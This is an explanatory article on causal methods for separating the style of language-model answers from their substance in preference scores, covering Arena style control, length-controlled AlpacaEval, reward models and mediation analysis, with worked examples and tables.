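# Style as a confounder or a mediator in causal analyses of preference scores

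## Preference scores and the problem of separating style from substance

A preference score measures how strongly readers favor one answer, or one AI model's answers in general, over the alternatives. Developers of language models get these scores from people's votes, from another language model's verdicts, or from a model they have trained to predict votes. With all three sources, longer answers and answers with more formatting often score higher. Analysts try to remove this influence of presentation from the scores by adding measures of style to a regression or by rewriting answers so that only one property changes. Both methods assume that style can be separated from content. This assumption often fails because a longer or better-organized answer may contain more information or explain it more clearly, and correcting for style can then remove credit for some of what made the answer good.

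### From votes to ratings

One of the most influential sources of votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and that the company Arena now runs. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose pairwise comparison because it doesn't require many different people to apply the same grading scale consistently, which is hard to achieve. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

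The Bradley–Terry model turns these wins and losses into one strength rating per competitor. It is a logistic regression in which the probability that model *i* beats model *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths, β:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so the analyst has to pin one competitor to a fixed value. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a leaderboard similar to Chatbot Arena, puts Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. Leaderboards usually also stretch the strengths onto a scale borrowed from chess, on which the formula for two ratings *R* becomes

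$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A model that wins 64 of every 100 votes against a rival is rated 100 points higher. If the rival leads a third model by the same margin, the first model stands 200 points above the third, and the formula predicts that it would win 76% of their matchups, even if no visitor has ever compared the two. Gaps at the top of the table are much smaller. On 24 November 2026, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,539 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528. An 11-point gap corresponds to a win probability of 51.6%. With margins that small, a slight general preference for bullet points could change the order of the top models.

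Chatbot Arena at first used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after every game. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that Elo suits AI models less well because chess players improve over a career, so the order of their games matters, while a model stays the same between releases. Arena later switched to Bradley–Terry, which uses all the votes at once. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding extra variables among the reasons for using Bradley–Terry. Style control depends on this because it adds differences in style features to a preference regression to compare ratings at equal style.

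### LLM judges and reward models

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, and developers want scores while they are still building a model. One substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, a test that uses such a judge. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions. For each pair of answers, a version of GPT-4 estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

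A reward model gives a numerical score to a single answer. Its training data are comparisons in which somebody preferred one answer to another, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answer tends to score higher. The formula is again Bradley–Terry, with the scores of two answers in place of the strengths of two competitors. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the predicted probability that a reader prefers the first is 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measurement. A reward model can learn only what the comparisons contain, and another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out that people make these judgments under time pressure and may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

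Reward models matter most in training. In the standard recipe, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow requests, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally adjust the language model toward those of its answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this kind of preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. Reward models have recently begun to be used in place of voters as well. Arena trained one on millions of votes and uses it to rank new models within an hour of release. Arena's *AutoEval scores* reports that, in a test on models released after the training data ended, this ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and that the text version of the reward model predicts human preferences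 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5.

AI companies and investors use preference scores to make decisions. Companies test unreleased model variants on Arena under code names before choosing which to publish, and Arena sells evaluations to companies and AI laboratories. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using Arena's ratings to judge billions of dollars of investment.

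### Style and substance

Style here means measurable features of presentation, such as length, bold text, lists, headers, emoji and tone. Substance is what an answer says, including whether it is correct, complete and relevant. Suppose someone asks how to get mold off bathroom tiles, and a model replies, "Spray the tiles with diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, scrub and rinse." One longer answer adds, "Never combine it with vinegar or ammonia, because the mixture releases a poisonous gas." Another adds, "The method is simple: apply diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, then scrub and rinse." Each addition is fourteen words long, so a word count can't distinguish the answer that adds a warning the reader needs from the one that repeats itself.

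Measured preferences for length mix the two cases. On Scale AI's leaderboard, answers that were 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Different models wrote those answers, so the longer ones may have come from better models. Dubois and colleagues came closer to isolating length by changing the instructions to a single model. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. But detail is also substance, so the judge may have liked either the length or the additional information.

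The boundary between style and substance is debatable. *MedArena* (2026), a study of clinicians' votes on medical answers, treats the presence of citations as a style variable. But doctors can use a citation to check a claim, so it is at least partly substance.

Votes also don't establish which answers have better substance. In 2026, Arena had search agents check about two million factual claims from its battles and found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factual accuracy and its popularity with voters. Arena noted that a long answer full of facts can look comprehensive and win the vote while introducing errors. An analyst testing whether length is a proxy for quality therefore cannot use votes to measure quality.

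### Confounders, mediators and adjustment

A third variable related to both a supposed cause and its outcome can be a confounder or a mediator, and which it is determines how an analysis should treat it.

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Among schoolchildren, those with bigger feet read better because older children have bigger feet and have had more years of lessons, so age is the confounder. Adjusting for age means comparing children of the same age, and the apparent advantage of big feet then disappears. A regression makes this comparison by estimating coefficients for age and foot size together. The coefficient for foot size then estimates how reading ability differs with foot size among children of the same age.

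A mediator is a step between the cause and the outcome. For example, a commuter who sets an earlier alarm catches an earlier bus and gets to work on time, so the bus is the mediator. An analyst who adjusts for the bus compares commuters on the same bus who set different alarms, and finds that the alarm makes almost no difference. This is the correct answer to whether an early alarm helps in some way other than through the bus, but it is badly wrong as an answer to whether people should set their alarms earlier.

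The arithmetic is the same in both cases. A table of alarms, buses and arrival times doesn't show that the bus is a mediator, so the analyst has to know what causes what. The two terms are easy to mix up, in research on language models and elsewhere. *Selection for Short-Nose and Small Size Creates a Behavioural Trade-Off in Dogs*, a study of whether the shape of a dog's head explains its behavior, tests body weight as a mediator but calls it a confounder in the same passage.

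### One regression under two descriptions

The same confusion appears in work on preference scores. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added differences in length and formatting to the site's Bradley–Terry regression. They called these variables confounders and expected the adjusted ratings to be closer to each model's intrinsic ability, though they granted that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A few months earlier, Dubois and colleagues had added a length difference to a very similar logistic regression for AlpacaEval. They described length as an "undesirable mediator" and asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length, but they used the term "confounders" in their abstract.

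Most later leaderboards have kept the word confounder. Scale AI applies it to length, formatting and loading time, and *MedArena* lists its style variables under confounder analysis. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) instead treats length as a "post-treatment variable", meaning one that the training itself changed. The study examined why a detector found fewer disclosures in a model's answers after training on style, which had also made the answers far shorter. The researchers first adjusted for length, but discarded the result because the training had affected length.

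If length is a confounder, the raw rating is distorted, and the adjusted rating is a better estimate of the same quantity. If length is a mediator, the raw rating correctly describes how the models' actual answers compared, and the adjusted rating describes how they would compare if they were equally long. Someone choosing an assistant to use as it is may care about the raw rating, while a developer who can set answer length separately may care more about the adjusted one.

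In comparisons between models, style is better described as a mediator. The site picks a model before the model writes its answer, so the pick can affect the answer's length, but the length can't affect the pick. Unlike length and formatting, an answer's position on the screen is not part of what the model wrote, so adjusting for it removes no information about quality. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the company found that voters in one type of battle favored the answer on the left, and added a term to the regression to adjust for this. Confounding is a better description when the question is whether length itself wins votes, because a model's ability may cause both longer answers and more wins. Li and colleagues named a correlation between length and real quality as a limitation of their own analysis.

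Votes alone do not show how much of the preference for style is a preference for quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, gives two possible explanations. Presentation may sway users regardless of content, in which case style control removes a bias, or stronger models may write clearer structure as part of better answers, in which case it discards a useful signal. In the study's data, models that used more formatting on average lost more rating under style control (correlation −0.98), a pattern that either explanation would produce. Arena wrote in July 2026 that rewarding style "is not an incorrect thing to do", because an assistant has to communicate well, and that the deeper worry is polished writing that hides errors.

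### What depends on the answer

Adjusting for style changes leaderboard positions. When Li and colleagues first did so, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On Scale AI's leaderboard, controlling for length alone was enough to move Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. In August 2025 Arena returned its leaderboard for search-assisted answers to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Betting contracts on which company will top the text leaderboard have used rankings both with and without style control. A contract reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* settled on the ranking with style control, while the contracts for December 2026 settle on the ranking without it.

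The consequences for training are larger, because an assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model favors length, training produces longer answers whether or not they contain anything more. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that lost the most places under their length correction were open models trained on human preferences, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward length. In April 2025, Arena stated that Meta had not made it clear that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was customized to optimize for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

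Removing the reward for length can also remove the reward for useful content. In the bleach example, a correction based on word count lowers the scores of both longer answers by the same amount. If that amount cancels everything the warning added to the score, training on the corrected score no longer favors the answer with the warning over the short one without it.

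## Deciding which causal effect to estimate

The same adjustment for length can give a correct answer to one question and a poor answer to another, so an analyst has to settle on the question before choosing a method. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, divide causal analysis into three steps. The analyst first states the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, then shows that the available data could determine it if there were enough of them (identification), and finally estimates it from the limited sample (estimation). Studies of preference scores often don't state the estimand. *MedArena*, for example, presents its style adjustment as a way to separate substance from superficial presentation, but doesn't specify whether the adjusted ratings should predict doctors' votes on answers of equal length and, if so, at what length.

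The estimand must also specify whose preference it measures. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) considers an LLM judge that systematically favors long answers, with no human labels to check it against. Collecting more of the judge's verdicts gives a more precise estimate of which model the judge prefers, but it can't show which model is more useful to people.

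### Two treatments, two causal diagrams

In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to their effects. When comparing models, the treatment is the choice of model and the outcome is the vote. The model affects the style and substance of the answer, and both affect the vote. The question affects style, substance and the vote, because a request for a recipe makes a list more likely and some questions make voters value detail more. Style is a mediator because it is on a path from the treatment to the outcome. Voters on an anonymous site don't know which model they are reading, so the choice of model can affect the vote only through the text. The model's "direct" effect, meaning the part not mediated by style, is therefore the effect of everything in the text that the style variables don't measure.

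Frauen and colleagues treat the question as a confounder in this comparison, which is right when the question influences which model answers. For example, some companies use a router, a program that sends each question to one of several models. If the router sends the hard questions to the largest model, that model looks worse than it is. When a site picks models at random, the question doesn't influence which model answers, so it can't confound the overall comparison.

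The diagram changes when the treatment is an attribute of the text, such as whether the answer is correct. An able writer tends to get the answer right and also to format it well, so arrows run from the writer's ability to correctness and formatting, and from each of these to the score. Formatting is not a step between correctness and the score, but correct answers will score higher partly because they are often well formatted. An analyst who wants the effect of correctness has to compare answers with the same formatting, which blocks the path from ability through formatting to the score. Researchers commonly call a correlated attribute like formatting a confounder, although the common cause is, strictly speaking, the writer's ability.

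The choice of diagram depends on the attributes. A complete answer needs more words than an incomplete one, so the diagram has an arrow from completeness to length. An analyst who estimates the effect of completeness at equal length excludes any effect the added length has on the preference score.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Potential outcomes make the definitions exact. Write *Y(a)* for the outcome that would occur if model *a* answered, *M(a)* for the style that model *a* would use, and *Y(a, m)* for the outcome if model *a* answered in style *m*. A model left to itself writes in its own style, so *Y(a)* equals *Y(a, M(a))*. With *E* for the average over questions and voters, a comparison of model A with model B has these effects:

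$$\text{Total effect} = E[Y(A)] - E[Y(B)]$$

$$\text{Controlled direct effect at } m = E[Y(A, m)] - E[Y(B, m)]$$

$$\text{Natural direct effect} = E[Y(A, M(B))] - E[Y(B, M(B))]$$

$$\text{Natural indirect effect} = E[Y(A, M(A))] - E[Y(A, M(B))]$$

The total effect compares models A and B as they are. The controlled direct effect compares them when both use one style that the analyst chooses. The natural direct effect compares them when A uses the style that B would have used on each question. The natural indirect effect is the change in A's score when only its style changes, from B's to its own.

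Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect when every patient takes the same dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect when each patient takes the dose they would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for them only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the chosen dose is large enough for the drug to work.

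A controlled direct effect could compare the models with every answer fixed at 200 words. A natural direct effect lets length vary with the question as it does in model B's answers, so a question about a capital city still gets one line and a request for an essay gets several pages. Dubois and colleagues aim to estimate a direct effect in which each answer is as long as the baseline model's.

### Two models that write at different lengths

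Suppose that models A and B each play against the same fixed opponent. Their results are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, with the win rate in brackets:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 (77%) | 0.6 (65%) |
| Model B | 0.5 (62%) | 0.2 (55%) |

Left to themselves, model A writes long answers and model B writes short ones. Each practical question then picks out its own pair of cells:

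| Question | Effect | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead is A as the models are now? | Total effect | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 |
| How far ahead would A be if it wrote at B's length? | Natural direct effect | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| How much does A gain by writing at its own length? | Natural indirect effect | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 |
| How far ahead would A be if both wrote short answers? | Controlled direct effect, short | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
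| How far ahead would A be if both wrote long answers? | Controlled direct effect, long | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 |

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, A would beat B in 73% of direct matchups with the models as they are now, in 60% if both wrote short answers, and in 67% if both wrote long ones. On the Elo scale used in chess, A's lead would be 174, 69 and 122 points, respectively. The gap at equal length depends on which length is chosen, because the extra length raises A's score by 0.6 and B's by only 0.3. A developer who plans to ship a terse assistant needs the comparison at short length.

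The share of A's lead that comes from length also depends on which model is held fixed while length changes. Pearl defines the indirect effect by keeping the reference model, B, and giving it A's length, which yields 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, defines it by keeping A and changing its length from B's to its own, which yields the 0.6 in the table. Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, note that a total effect can be split in more than one way. Here the total of 1.0 is either 0.4 direct and 0.6 indirect, or 0.7 direct and 0.3 indirect.

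The two splits differ in where they count the interaction between model and length. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* presents a formula, originally VanderWeele's, that isolates this interaction. In the example it is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is how much more A gains from length than B would. Length can therefore correctly be said to explain either 60% or 30% of A's lead, and neither figure means much until the analyst says which definition it uses.

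Real answers differ in more than length. *A Framework for Mediation Analysis with Multiple Exposures, Multivariate Mediators* (Long, Irajizad and colleagues, 2020), a study of genes and proteins, treats a set of mediators as one block to avoid specifying how they affect each other. This suits style features too, because turning a paragraph into a list also changes its length. However, the analyst gets only one indirect effect for style as a whole, without separate shares for length and bold text.

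### The effect of an attribute

To find out what a reward model responds to, an analyst has to treat an attribute of the text as the cause. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute on a reward model's score *R*. They write *X* for the prompt, *Y(1)* for the answer with the attribute and *Y(0)* for the same answer without it. In this notation *Y* is a text and no longer an outcome. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

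$$\text{ATE} = E[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))]$$

The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average taken over only the answers that already have the attribute, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is taken over only the answers that lack it.

These averages can differ a great deal. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a dataset contain lists, mostly in reply to requests for instructions, and removing the lists would lower their scores by 0.8 on average. The other answers are mostly explanations and opinions, and adding lists would raise their scores by only 0.2 on average. The ATT is then 0.8, the ATU is 0.2, and the ATE is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. A developer who fears that training will fill every answer with lists should look at the ATU, which measures how much adding a list raises the scores of answers that had none. A developer considering removing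 lists from existing answers needs the ATT.

A reward model can score any text, but a dataset rarely contains the same answer both with and without its list. Comparing the average scores of different answers doesn't solve this problem. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which very negative answers also contain more typos. The gap in average score between positive and negative answers then includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even if the reward model doesn't respond to sentiment at all. The definitions also assume that "the same answer without the attribute" has a clear meaning, which is doubtful for an attribute as vague as helpfulness.

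### What a random choice of model leaves unsettled

On a site that picks models at random, the questions and voters that each model gets differ only by chance. This is enough to identify the total effect among the site's visitors. Direct and indirect effects require more, because they involve the effect of style on votes, and nobody assigns style at random. VanderWeele gives four conditions for the usual estimates to have a causal meaning:

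- The analyst has adjusted for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome.
- The analyst has adjusted for every common cause of the mediator and the outcome.
- The analyst has adjusted for every common cause of the treatment and the mediator.
- The treatment doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome.

Choosing the model at random rules out common causes of the model and style, or of the model and votes, but style and votes can still share causes. VanderWeele illustrates the problem with a randomized trial in which psychotherapy reduced depressive symptoms. Patients who received the therapy also took more antidepressants, so the pills might have explained the benefit. A regression that includes antidepressant use makes the pills look harmful, almost certainly because patients who were doing worse were more likely to take them.

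Question difficulty can distort the apparent effect of length in the same way. If a model writes more on hard questions and loses more often on them, long answers will look less popular than they would if compared with shorter answers to the same question. This error also biases the estimate of the direct effect, because the analyst uses the estimated effect of length to work out how the models would compare at equal length.

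Adjusting for length can even create bias. Suppose a terse model writes 100 words on simple questions and 200 on demanding ones, while a wordy model writes 200 and 300. Both models get the same mix of questions. An analyst who compares only their 200-word answers is comparing the terse model on demanding questions with the wordy model on simple ones. If the fixed opponent does badly on demanding questions, the terse model will appear stronger even if the two are equally good.

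Length is a collider here, meaning that two arrows point to it, one from the model and one from the question. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that bias can come from failing to adjust for a confounder or from adjusting for a collider. *When less conditioning provides better estimates*, a study of research on social mobility, finds the same problem in estimates of how a mother's education affects her child's. Adjusting for the father's education links the mother's education to other, unrecorded characteristics of the father that also affect the child.

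Substance is the most awkward common cause of length and votes. In the bleach example, the better model adds a warning about poisonous gas, which makes the answer longer and also wins votes. The model caused the warning, so the last of VanderWeele's conditions fails. If the analyst leaves the warning out of the regression, the coefficient for length includes some of the warning's effect on votes. If the analyst includes it, the regression compares equally complete answers, so the estimated effect of the model leaves out the votes it won by being more complete. According to VanderWeele, ordinary regression can't estimate a controlled direct effect in this situation, but special methods can if the analyst has measured the common causes.

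Mittinty and Vansteelandt deal with such cases by redefining the effects so that the indirect effect covers only the path that runs straight from the treatment to the mediator. In the bleach example, the words the model needs for the warning would count toward the direct effect, along with the warning itself. Only the length the model adds for other reasons, such as repetition, would count as an effect of style. This comes closer to what most people want from style control than equal length does. But it requires a measure of completeness, which leaderboards that record only votes and style features don't have.

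Analysts can at least calculate how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a result. VanderWeele describes a bound that applies if the other conditions hold. Let γ be the largest factor by which the hidden cause could multiply A's chance of winning at a given length. Let λ be the largest factor by which the hidden cause could be more common among A's answers than among B's at a given length. The hidden cause can then inflate the direct effect, expressed as a ratio of win rates, by at most

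$$B = \frac{\gamma\lambda}{\gamma + \lambda - 1}$$

In the two-model example, A wins 65% and B wins 55% at short length, a ratio of 1.17. A hidden cause with both factors at about 1.63 could account for all of A's advantage.

With logistic regression, the change in ratings after adding style variables is an unreliable estimate of the effect of style, because coefficients can grow when the analyst adds any variable that predicts the outcome. Suppose that model A wins 88% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while model B wins 73% and 27%. A's lead is 1.0 in log-odds on both kinds of question. If half the questions are easy, A wins 69% overall and B wins 50%, a lead of only 0.8. Adding the type of question to the regression raises A's lead from 0.8 to 1.0, although both models faced the same mix of questions. When an analyst adds style variables, this growth can hide part of the fall that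 mediation would cause. VanderWeele concludes that this method generally understates the indirect effect when the outcome is common, as it always is with preference votes.

### Combinations of features that rarely occur

In the example of the terse and the wordy model, the analyst could remove the bias by comparing answers to the same type of question. But on demanding questions the terse model always writes 200 words and the wordy model always writes 300, so there would be no answers of equal length to compare. Causal analysis needs overlap, also called positivity, meaning that each version of the treatment sometimes occurs at each level of the variables the analyst adjusts for. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* includes a version of this among the requirements for natural effects, namely that the treated group must sometimes have the mediator values that would occur without treatment.

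Models A and B fail this requirement. Model A never writes short answers and model B never writes long ones, so the 0.6 and the 0.5 in the table don't come from any votes. An analyst would have to extrapolate them from how other models perform at other lengths, or instruct the models to change the length of their answers and collect new votes. The existing votes could directly show only the total effect of 1.0.

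An analyst can't isolate the effect of a text attribute, such as a polite tone, by giving a regression the whole text to adjust for everything else. The text determines the tone, so answers with the same text never differ in tone. Gui and Veitch solve this by reducing each text to two predictions, the expected outcome if the text has the attribute and the expected outcome if it doesn't. This keeps the information needed to remove confounding and drops information that only reveals whether the attribute is present. The method works only if texts with similar predictions still vary enough in whether they have the attribute.

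*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains what these conditions mean for reward models. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is which answer a person prefers. The paper begins with three standard assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that prompt and pair of answers. Unconfoundedness means that no hidden factor affects both which texts people see and what they prefer. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers could occur.

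Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts, since a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add two assumptions about features. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features captures everything in the texts that affects preferences, and latent positivity means that every combination of those features can occur. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions let an analyst predict the preference between two new answers from the average preference between earlier answers with the same features.

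Latent positivity, the assumption that every combination of latent features can occur in the data, is harder to satisfy when style and substance are correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. The data then contain little evidence about whether people like an answer's length or its completeness.

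They tested the consequences on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They simulated a person whose preference depended one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, and trained reward models on this person's choices without revealing either rating. The training sets differed in how strongly the two qualities were correlated. The researchers then tested each reward model on new answers with the same correlation, and on answers where the correlation was negative:

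| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation made almost no difference on familiar data, so an ordinary test on held-out data would not have revealed that the reward models had failed to separate the two qualities. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. Every combination of qualities remained possible in this experiment, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the loss to a shortage of informative data, which a large enough dataset could in principle overcome. More data would not help if two features always occurred together.

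### Users who judge answers to their own questions

On voting sites, the person who writes the question also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that this can violate unconfoundedness, and they believe they are the first to address the problem in preference learning. Their example is a population of medical experts and laypeople. Experts ask about niche topics and so receive detailed answers full of jargon, which they are also more likely than laypeople to prefer. A reward model trained on the combined votes may learn to score jargon highly whenever the topic is specialized, although a layperson with the same question might not like it.

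Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage using HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. In one part, people asked for assistance and judged which answer was more helpful. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful behavior and judged which answer was less harmful. Other researchers had added synthetic labels so that each pair of answers had a label for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then vary how often the judge's goal matched the type of prompt, from half the time, as if prompts were assigned at random, to always, as in the original data.

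Reward models trained only on examples where the judge's goal matched the prompt type did well on new examples of the same kind. On mismatched examples, such as a judge of helpfulness reading answers to a provocative prompt, accuracy fell to just under 55%, not far above guessing. This happened with all three designs tested. Including some mismatched examples in the training data improved accuracy on such examples. A design with a separate output for each goal then did better than one that took the goal as an additional input, and it improved further when the researchers also trained it to discard information that revealed the judge's goal. All three designs were given each judge's goal, which developers who collect votes from the public usually don't know.

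When a site picks models at random, differences in voters' expertise don't bias the total effect in a comparison between models, because experts and laypeople are equally likely to be shown each model. The result is a valid average for the people who use the site. These differences can still bias the direct effect, because expertise influences both the length of the answers and the votes, and the site doesn't record it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting different data by assigning prompts to people at random, asking voters for their reasons, and deliberately varying one feature of an answer at a time.

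## Fitting a regression that adjusts for style

Most later style adjustments follow one of two regressions from 2024. Style control on Chatbot Arena adjusts ratings from human votes, and length-controlled AlpacaEval adjusts win rates from an LLM judge. Both add style terms to a logistic regression, then report the rating or win rate it estimates when the two answers have the same style.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

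Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024 on the blog of LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The ordinary Bradley–Terry regression has one strength β per model. Style control adds one coefficient γ per style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The four *z* values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Fitting the regression estimates the β and γ values together. The leaderboard then ranks models by β alone, which is equivalent to setting every style difference to zero.

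Each *z* starts as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. For answers of 500 and 300 tokens, this is

$$\frac{500 - 300}{500 + 300} = 0.25$$

Li and colleagues divide by the sum because 20 extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (a relative difference of 0.02) but matter a great deal between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). Finally, they rescale each feature to have a standard deviation of 1 over all battles, which makes the coefficients comparable.

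The coefficient for length was 0.249. Suppose the relative length differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, so that the difference between a 500-token answer and a 300-token answer is exactly one standard deviation. The longer answer then gains 0.249 in log-odds, or 43 points on the rating scale, and would win 56% of votes if the two models were equally strong and used the same formatting. If model A always wrote 500 tokens to model B's 300 and won 60% of their battles, its lead would be 70 points before style control and 27 points after.

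Votes between those two models alone could not have produced the 0.249. A's answers are always longer by the same ratio, so the effect of length cannot be separated from A's strength. The estimate comes mainly from pairs of models whose length difference varies, where battles with an unusually large difference can be compared with battles with a small one. Style control then applies this estimate to the usual length differences between models, which assumes that a model's usual verbosity wins votes at the same rate as an occasional long answer.

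Li and colleagues fitted the regression with different sets of features:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the regression includes length. Answers with more list items tend to be longer, so without a length term, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length.

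The choice of features also affects the ranks. The following table shows the leaderboard in August 2024, when the method was new, not the current standings. Models with similar ratings could share a rank.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
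| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Li and colleagues list Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at 6th with both adjustments. On questions the site classed as hard, it rose from 4th to 3rd, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

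Li and colleagues call length and formatting confounders, and argue that including them in the regression lets an analyst "attribute any increase in strength to the confounder, as opposed to the model". But length and formatting are mediators when comparing models, so the adjusted β estimates a direct effect. Li and colleagues also say their regression can't handle reasoning questions where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and better. They planned randomized trials of length and formatting to address such cases.

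### The same features on another site

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In their own study, ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people voted on the results in blind comparisons. The researchers fitted the regression the same way Arena does and describe details that the 2024 post left out. They remove blocks of code before counting formatting marks, count each feature over every turn of a conversation, and set a difference to zero when neither answer has the feature. A tie counts as half a win.

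The study collected votes in two rounds, the second after the agents had trained their models further on the first round's votes. Huang and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for each round (shown to two decimal places):

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round (95% interval) | Second round (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
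| Lists | 0.03 | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold | 0.02 | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

Arena's coefficient for length lies inside both intervals, but its coefficient for lists lies below both. An analyst who borrowed Arena's coefficients would therefore have corrected too little for lists in this setting, where the voters, questions and models all differed from Arena's. But the new estimates are imprecise, because they rest on 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The coefficients seem steadier on Arena itself, where *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (LMArena, 2025) reports that they were fairly stable over time.

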